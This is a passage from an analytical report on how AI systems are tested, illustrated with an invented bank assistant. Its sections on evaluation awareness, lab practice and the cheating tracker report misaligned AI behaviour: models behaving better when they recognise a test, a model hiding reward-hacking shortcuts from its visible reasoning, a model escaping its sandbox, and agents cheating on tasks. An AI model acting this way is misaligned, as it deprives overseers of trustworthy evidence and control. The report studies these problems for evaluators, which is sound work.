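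No single safeguard has to stop every attack if the system has several. *IH-Challenge* (2026) tested this with 127 people who refined their attacks on a small OpenAI model. The attackers succeeded on 36% of tasks against the ordinary model. Further training on which instructions should take priority reduced this to 12%, and adding an output monitor reduced it to 7%.

The effect of the training is convincing, especially because the attackers made more attempts per task against the trained model (52 on average, compared with 33). The monitor's effect is less certain. The attackers succeeded on about 19 of 268 tasks with it and 31 of 265 without it, a difference that could be due to chance. They also made fewer attempts per task when it was on.

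Both of these safeguards depend on software interpreting text correctly, so the same disguise might get past both. The bank could add a safeguard that doesn't, by having its payment system accept only payments to people the customer has already approved in the banking app, up to a daily limit. If the assistant can't change that rule, no prompt can make it do so, and the bank knows the most a customer could lose in a day without having to predict attackers' methods.

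Such a rule still has to work as intended, and the bank can test that in the ordinary way. The rule also doesn't help with harm that has no natural limit, such as when the assistant reveals someone's balance to a stranger and the bank can't take the information back.

### What should trigger a new test

A test result applies only to the configuration tested, and configurations change quickly. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 appeared on 1 September 2026. Its successor, Fable 5.2, followed on 9 November, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). A bank that began a ten-week assessment of version 5.1 on 1 September would have finished just as version 5.2 came out.

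The same model can also behave differently in two products. Anthropic releases Fable with strict safeguards on biology and cybersecurity, and gives vetted users the same model with looser safeguards under the name Mythos. A test of how often one refuses questions in those fields is weak evidence of how often the other does. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) adds that changes to a system's memory, workflows or rules for using tools can alter its behaviour even if the model stays the same. It recommends testing the complete configuration that people will use.

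Reynolds lists events that should reopen an assessment, including a model update, a revised prompt, a change to the documents a system searches, a new type of request and a shift in the failures users experience. After each event, testers need to recheck only the conclusions it affects.

| Change | What to test again | What the bank can reuse |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | All four risks, and the judge's accuracy on the new model's answers | Questions, written criteria and test environment |
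| Revised instructions or filters | The behaviour that the change targets, plus a sample for each other risk | Questions, criteria and, usually, the judge |
| New mortgage documents | Answers about mortgages, after updating the answer key | Most results on other products |
| New tool or access to more data | Disclosure, and every action that the tool permits | Tests of the tools that were already there |
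| New group of customers, such as speakers of another language | All four risks for that group | Results for existing customers |
| Serious incident or rise in complaints | The failure concerned and others with the same cause | Conclusions that the incident doesn't contradict |

Incidents are on the list because new evidence can undermine an earlier conclusion even if the system has not changed. In its card for version 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk that misaligned behaviour would cause catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low", citing recent incidents in its cybersecurity tests.

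For each update, *RADE* (2026) recommends two sets of questions. A permanent set shows whether old faults have returned, and a fresh set shows how the system handles requests that differ from the old ones. The paper also proposes a simple measure of behavioural drift between two versions:

drift = requests with a different type of outcome / all requests tested

The types of outcome might be answering, declining, referring the customer to an adviser and carrying out an action. If an update changes the type for 60 of the bank's 2,000 permanent questions, drift is 3%. Some of the changes may be improvements, so staff need to read all 60. The measure also misses some serious errors. If the assistant used to quote the correct mortgage rate of 4.1% and now quotes 4.9%, both count as answering, so the measure shows no drift. The bank also has to score correctness.

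Comparing each question with its earlier result is better than comparing averages, because improvements and new faults can cancel out in an average. In an experiment Reynolds describes, adding irrelevant material to benchmark questions typically moved overall scores by less than one percentage point, but it moved results on individual questions by nearly seven points on average. Results can also stay exactly the same because the system keeps making the same serious mistake.

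Frequent retesting is expensive because each repeat of the disclosure test would take another 3,000 prompts. A bank might therefore prefer to monitor the assistant in use and step in when something goes wrong. Monitoring can reveal problems that nobody thought to test for, but Reynolds objects that relying on it for a high-stakes system only shifts the consequences of uncertainty, in this case onto customers. Monitoring also depends on someone noticing the failure, and a customer may never find out that the mortgage rate they received was wrong.

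The bank can lower the cost of retesting by staying on a fixed model version until it has tested the next one. It can then run the new version in the background, where it answers real customer questions but only staff see the answers. This protects customers from the new version's mistakes, but it tests long conversations poorly because customers are replying to the old version's answers.

Both methods require the supplier's cooperation. If a supplier replaces the model without notice or won't explain what has changed, Reynolds recommends approving the system only for a narrower use or with conditions. The bank could run a small set of fixed questions every day to catch unannounced changes, but a small set will catch only large or widespread ones.

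### Models that recognise a test

A retest is useful only if the assistant behaves the same way during the test as it does with customers. Researchers call a model's ability to tell a test from real use "evaluation awareness". Developers have reported on it in system cards, the documents they publish about new models. According to *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), the 2025 card for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 reported that the rate at which the model said it was in a test rose from 20% to 80% during training.

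The November 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5.2, quoted in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), used a different measure. In 43% of transcripts from automated audits, a judge found internal signs that the model had treated the situation as a test and that this had influenced a choice. For three earlier models, the share was between 32% and 36%. The 43% figure can't be compared with the 80% figure, which is based on what a model wrote rather than on its internal activity.

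*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to issue an assessment of a leading model's alignment. The model frequently said it was being tested, so the evaluator considered the test results unreliable.

Li and colleagues showed 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked which were which. Each model's score is roughly the chance that it rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of the three commercial developers did better than its predecessors. Because the researchers asked the question outright, the results don't show how often models consider the question unprompted or act on the answer.

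A model's recognition that it is being tested matters to a tester only if it changes the model's behaviour, and the evidence on this is mixed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were in a test. It also cites evidence that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities. A high recognition score is therefore not enough to dismiss a test result.

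A small experiment suggests, however, that a newer model follows rules more often when it is told it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task that tempted it to take a forbidden shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same line made little difference for Fable 5.1, which took the shortcut in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. The experiment used a single task and peralice calls the work very tentative, but the drop for Fable 5.2 is large enough to take seriously.

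A model can also behave worse because it treats its situation as a test, as in those cybersecurity incidents at Anthropic. Recognition could therefore make a test result too good or too bad, and cheema criticises Anthropic's latest card for offering little estimate of the effect's direction or size. The criticism is fair, since a reader who knows only the 43% can't tell how to adjust the other results. Running the same tasks with and without a line that announces a test, as peralice did, would give only a rough estimate, because a model may treat the tasks as a test even without the line.

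One way to allow for the problem is to make tests more realistic by taking a real conversation, removing the last reply and having the model under test write a new one. Li and colleagues found that the model from the original conversation still influenced whether the conversation looked real, even after they had replaced the last nine messages. They recommend that testers publish a recognition score beside each safety result, which warns readers but doesn't correct the result.

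*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes an experiment in which Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test. They then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved during a test as it did with real users. A bank that reaches its model only through a supplier's interface can't do this, because the method requires access to the model's internals.

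The bank can instead score a random sample of live conversations by the criteria it uses in its test. If the assistant misstates interest rates in 2% of answers to similar questions in both the test and the sample, the model's ability to recognise a test is probably not distorting that result. This works for common failures, but a thousand live conversations may not include any attempts to obtain another customer's balance. To check for that kind of disclosure, the bank would still depend on tests that the model might recognise. Giving the assistant access only to the logged-in customer's records would be safer, because that protection doesn't depend on how the model behaves.

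## How laboratories and government institutes test

The written procedures start from a system with a stated use, such as the bank's assistant. Companies that develop the largest models start testing earlier, while they are still training the model. Outsiders know about this testing mainly from the companies' own reports and from the few assessors the companies give access to.

### What three developers report

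Anthropic ran its own cyberattack tests on Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 before releasing them in September 2026. In the system card, Anthropic reports that both models matched or beat the earlier Mythos 5. The company also judged that the models' ability to speed up its AI research was in line with current trends. METR, a non-profit that evaluates leading AI models, ran outside tests, and Anthropic describes the findings as consistent with that judgment.

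The card for version 5.2 followed in November and has a section on METR's report about Mythos 5.2's capabilities, as the commentator Mowshowitz shows in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026). Even a detailed card can be hard to use. The 43% figure for evaluation awareness counts only transcripts that a judge scored 6 or more on a scale of 1 to 10. A transcript in which the model recognised the test but acted no differently scores at most 5, so it is not counted. cheema found the wording confusing and the true extent of test recognition unclear.

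OpenAI combined several methods to test GPT-6 Astra. According to OpenAI's summary of the system card, Astra responded more safely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to difficult requests from real use and from human red teamers, without refusing harmless requests more often. Because OpenAI picked difficult requests, the results don't show how often an ordinary user sees a failure.

OpenAI staff and outsiders tried to jailbreak Astra. OpenAI then repeated attacks that had worked in earlier rounds, much as OWASP advises, and ran new rounds of automated red teaming with its latest attacking models. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests on its own set of cyberattack jailbreaks, while Sol refused 59%. Because OpenAI tested both models, this is reasonable evidence that Astra resists those attacks better, but it doesn't help a buyer compare Astra with Claude.

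OpenAI also used experts to find out what Astra could do, which refusal rates don't measure. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* describes an assessment in which the model found previously unknown weaknesses in a browser, broke out of the sealed environment around it and ran commands on the host computer.

Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) covers tests that tempted the model to sabotage safety monitoring, which it didn't do. The most useful disclosure is that Google accidentally penalised a model during a training run for taking shortcuts in its written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. A tester who read only the finished model's reasoning would have seen fewer shortcuts and might have reported an improvement.

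The Frontier Model Forum's *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, a brief from an industry body of AI developers, suggests that testers should often measure marginal risk, meaning the danger a model adds to what people can already find with a search engine. By that measure, an assistant that explains a well-known method of mortgage fraud may add almost no risk. The bank would still count the answer as a failure, because its own assistant gave it. The Forum accepts that absolute risk is sometimes the better measure, for example with harmful bias.

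The Forum's advice is otherwise close to the written procedures. It recommends that developers test systems as well as models, vary the wording of prompts, and examine both ordinary use and deliberate attacks.

### How long outsiders have before a release

Outside testers have often had very little time. The dates that miclchen collected in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* come from system cards and testers' reports:

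| Model | Outside tester | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | METR | Most of the work in one week |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | UK AISI | Access seven days before launch |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025) | METR | Two weeks |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | SecureBio, which tests for biological risks | Eight days |

A one-week limit restricts automated tests less than it restricts human testers. A program that sends one prompt every two seconds sends about 300,000 in seven days, which is the number the bank would need to show that leaks occur less than once in 100,000 conversations. A human red teamer who needs three days to understand how a model refuses requests has four left to attack it, and the developer has no time to fix what the tester finds on the last day.

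METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examines the risks of AI agents that developers use internally. It covers the four weeks from 16 February to 16 March, and Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw written reasoning. METR stated that, apart from exceptions noted in the report, no redacted information was important to its conclusions.

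Government institutes depend on developers for access to unreleased models, but they choose many of their own research questions. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises advice from three other members of the International Network. France's institute advises testers with little time to first identify which decision their work should inform, then begin with light tests that show whether a deeper one is worthwhile. This would help in an eight-day test, which leaves little time for results that can't change the decision to release.

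Singapore's institute examines how to test whole systems, from building a realistic environment to checking how the system reached its result. Canada's institute argues for being as transparent as possible about the purpose and method of testing, while withholding material such as working jailbreaks. Through this work and the Network's joint exercises, the institutes publish methods for others to use, whereas developers mainly have to decide whether their own models are ready.

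### METR at Anthropic

Longer access just before a release would not have revealed Google's training mistake. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for deception, argues more broadly against testing only the final version. A misaligned model could do damage inside the company long before release, for example by trying to corrupt its successor. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model. The final model may also recognise that it is being tested.

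Apollo cites an attack by OpenAI's systems on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The cause arose much earlier in development, so a test of the final version could not have caught it. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it wants to become an embedded evaluator (an assessor who works inside the company). Its argument is still convincing, at least for risks that arise before release. A bank that buys a finished model and wants to know whether it misstates interest rates has much less need for an assessor at the developer's office.

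Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR. The company said it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious people or competitors, but outsiders can examine that material and report their conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) adds that the six team members received company equipment and workspace.

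According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, putting in the equivalent of about two and a half full-time jobs. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment but received free use of Anthropic's models.

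METR wanted to know how fast Anthropic's models were improving, which nobody could learn by prompting just one of them. It estimated that progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if it were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast. This doesn't contradict the September system card, because a new model can be in line with the current trend even if that trend has become steeper.

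Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions, as Boero notes in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026). But it could remove any non-public information from METR's report. METR states in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

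METR was allowed to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, but they still have to trust METR's interpretation of evidence that METR says often had several plausible interpretations. METR had reported few important redactions in the spring assessment. The difference may be a result of deeper access, since an assessor who sees more trade secrets has more information that the company wants to hide.

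### Four assessors at OpenAI

In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors. The details in the table come from Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and OpenAI's statements quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

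| Assessor | Question | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Do models covertly work against their developers, and would safeguards detect it? | Six people for four months; selected models, training data and monitoring systems | Two public reports |
| METR | How did models misbehave in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward)? | Copies of the model from different stages, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | Subject to OpenAI's general terms |
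| Transluce, a non-profit research lab | How well do OpenAI's own tests capture deception, manipulation and cheating for reward? | Six weeks from early December; a handful of models, selected tests and many transcripts | Public report, without results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models | What do a model's internals show during training? | Researchers on site, with Goodfire's own software | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings made public |

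All four publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Under Apollo's terms, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish something it learned from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer mentioned that the company had skipped a test, for instance, Apollo would need OpenAI's confirmation or a record of the omission. If OpenAI refused to confirm it, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how this limited its conclusions.

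Transluce has similar rights. It can ask for more access during the six weeks, and it will publish what it requested and what OpenAI declined. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends. OpenAI pays for computing but pays no fee. Transluce can take disputes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the unredacted report.

The ban on publishing results about internal models is a serious restriction. Apollo argues that some of the worst risks arise from models in internal use, and Transluce will have access to at least one such model. If Transluce finds a problem in it, the committee will know but the public won't, unless the same problem appears in a released model.

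Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. Apollo can speak freely only with staff OpenAI approved in advance. If anyone else approaches Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation, so an employee with a safety complaint might well decide not to approach them.

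OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others, that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation, and that it expects to deepen these relationships. The lack of standards is a reasonable explanation for differences between the four agreements, but not for why OpenAI offered less than its chief executive, Altman, had promised two months earlier. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme and the choice of assessors but also concludes that the programme doesn't meet Altman's pledge.

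In September, Anthropic announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture, in which each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in the capacity to evaluate AI. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic agrees that there are no settled rules for what embedded evaluators should see, how they should report or who should fund them. Part 7 is unlikely to settle these questions, because its guidance can't oblige a company to open its records. Transluce plans to describe its working conditions with AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for minimum operating conditions, which would at least let readers compare one assessor's terms with another's.

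### The people who do the red teaming

Most companies that use AI have no embedded assessors, and their red teamers may have little say over what they test. *Organization Matters* describes this situation, drawing on interviews with 17 people in China who did red teaming or worked closely with it, including employees of technology companies, outside contractors and university researchers. The first two interviews helped refine the questions, and the other 15 lasted 46 minutes on average. The study sorted the responses into 266 codes and then into broader themes.

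The first of three obstacles they describe is organisational resistance. Red teaming usually began only after developers had built the software, and sometimes just before release, when a serious finding meant expensive changes. One contractor's team found it could pause the sensors behind a weather-forecasting system and generate false disaster warnings. Managers first thought the warnings might make good promotional material. Once they understood the weakness, they ordered the team to stop, and the defenders had no way to repair it. Another red teamer recalled a boss who hinted on the fifth day of testing that the defending team should win.

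The second obstacle is "organizational mediocracy", the paper's term for doing only what a regulator will check. A government project gave one expert a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms, and he wrote prompts to see whether the system would repeat them. An engineer at an online shop said her company aimed to be the second least compliant in its industry, since regulators would be unlikely to single it out. Critics of fixed procedures predicted this checklist problem, though here it came from regulation and commercial pressure rather than a testing standard.

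The third is inertia. Red teamers who work closely with developers learn how the defences work and start to think like the developers. One manager told his team not to bother with attacks that were already public, because the engineers would have fixed them. A regression test should check whether they have.

Red teams also had little power. In one project, six junior red teamers faced 17 senior engineers, and another team consisted of four part-time interns. Most participants had no formal psychological support, though some spent their days labelling violent or pornographic material. A tired intern who is afraid of annoying a senior engineer is likely to report fewer problems, whatever the written procedure requires.

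The study can't show how common these obstacles are, because it recruited participants through social networks and personal referrals, and more than half had under a year's experience. Companies elsewhere may also organise the work differently. But the examples show how an exercise could follow every phase of a written procedure and still fail because someone had decided beforehand which findings were welcome. The study recommends starting red teaming earlier and studying the people who will use the system. The bank could also protect the exercise by letting the red team report directly to someone who isn't responsible for the launch date.

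Microsoft has tried to bring in people with knowledge its own staff may lack. In July 2026, Siva Kumar introduced Microsoft's External Red Team Alliance (EXTRA) in *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming*. EXTRA works with universities, researchers and regional experts to find emerging risks and improve testing. The government institutes' multilingual exercise supports this approach, since annotators in different languages noticed different problems. EXTRA's success depends on how many serious faults its members find that Microsoft's own team has missed, and on whether product teams fix them.

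### One set of tests for several developers

System cards and embedded assessments each cover one company, so they don't help much in choosing between models. In early December 2026, the security start-up Gray Swan launched a public comparison, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (2026). One of its measures is how often AI agents cheat on tasks across 25 scenarios.

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
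|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

One tester ran the same scenarios on all five models, which removes several of the problems that make attack success rates hard to compare, so the large differences are convincing. If every scenario counts equally, Gemini 3.8 Flash must have cheated in at least 16 of the 25 to reach 62.8%, so a few odd scenarios can't explain its result. Google's two models are much further apart than the top three are from each other, so the developer's name is a poor guide to how a model will behave.

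The order of the top three is less certain. A model that cheated every time in one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 4%, almost exactly Fable's result. A different choice of scenarios could put Fable ahead of Astra, and thousands of repeated runs of the same scenarios would not remove that uncertainty. In the extreme case where all runs of a scenario end the same way, a model that never cheated in 25 scenarios could still cheat in up to 11% of similar new ones.

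The first three models appear to cheat far less than the last two on tasks like Gray Swan's. The cheating rates don't show how any of the models would treat the bank's customers, since an agent that never cheats can still misstate a mortgage rate. A model that recognises the scenarios as tests might also behave better in them than in actual use. The bank could use the tracker to rule out a model for an assistant with access to payments, but would still have to test the remaining candidates itself.

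### Practice and the drafts compared

The column on the drafts relies on the proposal for Part 8, the published scopes and Jeon's account of Part 7.

| | Standards drafts | Laboratories | Government institutes | Academic studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Consistent, comparable assessments of quality and safety (Part 8 proposal); guidance on red teaming (Part 7 scope) | Deciding whether to release a model, and finding faults to repair | Better test methods, and independent evidence on leading models | Explaining how tests and testers work, and where they fail |
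| Access | Attacks through prompts only (Part 8 proposal); no such limit in Part 7's scope | Full access for staff; negotiated access for outsiders | Whatever the developer grants, sometimes for a week | Mostly public products and open models; interviews with staff |
| Freedom of method | Objectives without minimum numbers (Part 8 proposal); three phases (Jeon) | Wide for staff; outsiders work within an agreed scope | Wide, except where institutes agree a shared protocol | Wide, within budget |
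| Reproducibility | A stated aim (Part 8 proposal) | Low for outsiders, who lack the tests and internal data | Mixed, even with the same judge and criteria | Often good with open models; low for interviews |
| Disclosure | Documentation and reporting are in scope, but the required details are not public | The company chooses; outside reports may contain redactions | Methods and many results, without dangerous details | Methods and results, with participants anonymous |

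Laboratories go furthest beyond the draft standards in the access they give outside assessors. Under Part 8 as its proposers described it, an assessor would send prompts to a finished system. METR examined staff numbers and computing power at Anthropic and will examine a training run at OpenAI. Developers also test agents that use tools, while Part 8 covers systems that return text. The best agreements let outside assessors tell readers what the company refused to show, a right that would be useful in any assessment.

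Test results are less comparable in practice than the drafts intend. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each choose their own tests and measures, so a reader can follow one company's progress but can't rank the three. A shared rule on recording prompts, attempts, settings and judge errors would help readers compare results, even if it set no thresholds. Gray Swan has shown that one organisation can run the same scenarios on several companies' models, though it used too few scenarios to distinguish between the best models.

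The Japanese procedure requires whoever plans the attacks to be independent, but independence is also weak in these cases. OpenAI selects its assessors, agrees on their scope and approves Transluce's staff, and the Chinese red teamers answered to managers who wanted the product to pass. An outside assessor can still do good work within a narrow scope, and under OpenAI's plan METR would set its own priorities inside the training run that OpenAI selects. But the company chooses what the assessor may examine, and a standard that describes only how to test would leave that choice with the company.

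## Reports, certification and legal use

Most people who rely on a test, such as a bank's board, a regulator or a buyer, see only a report and perhaps a certificate. If the report says only that an assistant "passed a disclosure test", the reader can't tell which version the testers examined, how hard they tried or what they would have counted as a failure.

### What a reader needs to know

Part 8 will cover best practices for documentation, according to ISO, but the published scope doesn't list them. Canada's AI Safety Institute has given more specific advice. Its 2026 guidance, ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, which the Canadian innovation ministry hosts, asks evaluators to report at least:

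- the purpose of the test and the kind of use it represents
- the method
- the version and settings of the model or system
- the uncertainty and limits of the result
- any conflicts of interest.

Each item needs more detail than it may seem to. The purpose includes whether the testers imitated ordinary customers or attackers, and whether they asked each question once or in hundreds of different ways. The method includes the judge model's version and prompt, or the instructions to human raters, and how many of the automated verdicts people checked. Readers also need the date of the questions, because the correct answers change with mortgage rates.

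The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science adds that testers who adjust their protocol should record each change, why they made it and how it affected the results, so that readers can check that the testers did not choose a scoring rule because of the score it gave.

The Canadian institute wants confidence intervals in almost every report. A model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly has a 95% interval of 74% to 89%, so a rival with 87 correct answers may be no better. But two models can differ in quality even when their intervals overlap. A rival with 91 correct answers would have an interval of about 84% to 95%, which overlaps with the first. Suppose that rival got every question right that the first model did, plus eight more. If the two were equally good, one of them would get all eight right and the other all eight wrong less than 1% of the time.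 Only someone who has the result for each question can make this comparison, so testers should publish those results even if they keep the questions private.

### A model finding

The table shows how the bank might report one invented result.

| Part of the finding | Text |
|---|---|
| Question | Does the assistant reveal a customer's balance, transactions or contact details to anyone not logged in as that customer? The bank accepts at most one leak in 1,000 such requests. |
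| System | Assistant 3.4, with the supplier's October 2026 model, version 12 of the bank's instructions and both filters on. Testers used a copy with 500 fictitious customers. |
| Method | From 23 to 27 November 2026, testers sent 3,400 unrelated prompts in English, each once and in a new conversation. A language model judged the answers, and two people read every answer it flagged. |
| Result | No leaks. The judge flagged 14 answers, and the readers found that none of them revealed customer data. |
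| Uncertainty | The judge caught 90 of 100 leaks that testers had written to check it. Allowing for the leaks it misses, the 95% upper bound is 0.098%. |
| Limits | The test did not cover long conversations, other languages or instructions hidden in documents. The prompts may differ from real requests. The result applies only to this version. |
| Interests | The bank's own staff ran the test. They report to the head of risk, who is not responsible for the launch date. |

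The bank needed more than 3,000 prompts because its judge misses some leaks. With 3,000, the upper bound would have been 0.11%, just over the limit.

The finding is slightly overstated, because the judge's 90% detection rate is an estimate from 100 examples. Those examples can't rule out a true rate of 83%, which would raise the upper bound to 0.106%, and the bank could no longer claim to have met its limit. About 3,650 prompts without a leak would have kept the upper bound within the limit even at 83%. Readers can discover this problem only because the report states how the bank checked its judge.

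### What testers may have to withhold

The bank could publish that table without helping a thief, but publishing the wording of a successful attack before fixing the fault would put customers at risk.

The Canadian institute suggests different levels of detail for three audiences. The public gets enough to understand the result. Trusted bodies, such as government institutes, can receive more sensitive material under suitable controls. The system's owner may need the full findings, including the successful attacks, to fix the faults. Where testers can't publish a dataset, they can explain how they built and checked it and perhaps include some made-up examples.

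Testers also withhold questions to prevent contamination. The institute proposes withholding part of every benchmark and comparing a model's scores on the public and private parts. How much to withhold is an open question. Developers can use published questions to generate similar ones for training, so the institute believes that testers must withhold a large share to reduce the risk substantially.

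This secrecy makes it harder to judge the test. Readers who can't see the 3,400 prompts don't know whether they include clever pretexts or only blunt requests for a stranger's balance. They also can't repeat the test or notice a badly written criterion. The bank also has a motive to call an embarrassing result a security matter. It could ask an outside assessor to read the prompts and publish an opinion on their quality. The report should at least state what the bank withheld, why, and whether the conclusion depends on it, as METR did after Anthropic redacted its evidence.

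### Three claims that sound alike

The bank's marketing department could turn the finding into any of these statements:

- "We tested our assistant according to ISO/IEC TS 42119-8."
- "Our assistant reveals customer data in fewer than one in 1,000 requests like those we tested."
- "Our assistant is safe."

The statement about procedure is the easiest to check. Conformity assessment means checking whether someone has met stated requirements, and either the bank or an outside body can do it. An assessor would compare the bank's plans, records and report with the requirements in Part 8.

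Conformity with Part 8 alone would not support the statement about leaks. If the final text leaves out quantities, as planned in the ISO/IEC proposal, an assessment could conform even if the assistant leaked in a fifth of its conversations, as long as the report gave that result accurately. The leak rate has to come from the test data, and the limit from somewhere else, such as the bank, a buyer or a regulator. China's standard includes pass marks, so conformity with it also gives some information about results.

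A good procedure gives readers more reason to believe the numbers. The proposers promise more "reliability and trust towards findings", which is a narrower aim than trust in the system, since a buyer could trust a finding and reject the assistant because of it.

The bank would need much more evidence to call the assistant safe. It would have to show that its list of risks was reasonably complete, that its limits were strict enough for the harm involved, that the tests resembled real use and that nothing important had changed since the testing. It would also need evidence about protections outside the model, such as controls on which records the assistant can read. Even then, "safe" would depend on how much remaining risk someone was willing to accept. One leak in 1,000 requests might be tolerable for opening hours, but too many for bank balances if thousands of strangers asked for them every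 day.

Part 8 could make this confusion more likely because it counts safety as part of quality. A buyer who reads that an assistant "underwent an international quality and safety assessment" may assume the assistant did well. The bank could avoid this by stating the result and the limit wherever it mentions the standard.

Part 7 supports even less. Because it contains only guidance, a certificate of conformity with it would mean little.

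### Certificates for organisations

Some companies already advertise a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems. A management system is the policies, responsibilities and procedures an organisation uses to run its work. According to IEC (2025), this certification covers organisations that provide, develop or use AI systems. An auditor might ask who at the bank is responsible for the assistant, how the bank assesses risks and what it does when a test reveals a fault.

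The certificate therefore applies to the organisation, not to how its products behave. A certified bank could follow its procedures carefully, accept a 2% rate of false statements and launch the assistant, even though an uncertified start-up might have a better one. The certificate can still matter to a buyer because test results soon go out of date, and a working management system makes the bank more likely to retest after the supplier changes the model.

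The value of a certificate also depends on who issues it. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, sets requirements for certifiers. It adds to ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that certify management systems. BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006* (2025) explains that certifiers' staff need specific competence criteria because this is a new market.

The contents list of ISO (2025) includes clauses on conflicts of interest, auditors' technical competence, the scope of a certificate and how clients may refer to it. Other clauses cover recertification, checks after certification, and suspending or withdrawing a certificate. A binding annex deals with audit time, which matters because a certifier that spent half a day auditing a large bank could charge less than one that spent two weeks.

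Certifying the assistant itself would require a different kind of scheme. ISO/IEC 17065 covers the certification of products, processes and services, and ISO (2025) notes that such schemes can incorporate 42006. The scheme's owner would still have to set the product's requirements. Part 8 could supply the test method, but apparently not the maximum leak rate. The owner would also need a rule for updates, because a certificate might otherwise remain valid after the certified version has been replaced.

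### The EU's code for model developers

The EU's AI Act gives some of these documents legal weight. It has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as the one inside the bank's assistant, and for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or law enforcement. The assistant is probably not high-risk because it only answers questions, but it probably would be if the bank let it assess loan applications.

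For the most capable general-purpose models, the main document is a voluntary code of practice from 2025. Independent experts appointed by the European Commission led the drafting of the code's *Safety & Security Chapter* (Future of Life Institute). The chapter applies to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. It names four such risks: loss of control over a model, large-scale cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. The drafters assumed that the obligations would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies.

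Appendix 3 of the chapter sets out how these companies should test their models before release:

- **Rigour.** Tests need internal validity (sound conclusions about what happened in the test), external validity (conclusions that hold outside it) and reproducibility.
- **Elicitation.** Testers must get at least as much out of the model as the relevant attackers could, and reduce the risk that it deliberately underperforms.
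- **Safeguards.** Tests must show how well safeguards hold up under attack, for example against jailbreaks.
- **Teams.** Testers need relevant expertise, a suitable budget and, where appropriate, access to the model's internals and to the version with the fewest safeguards.
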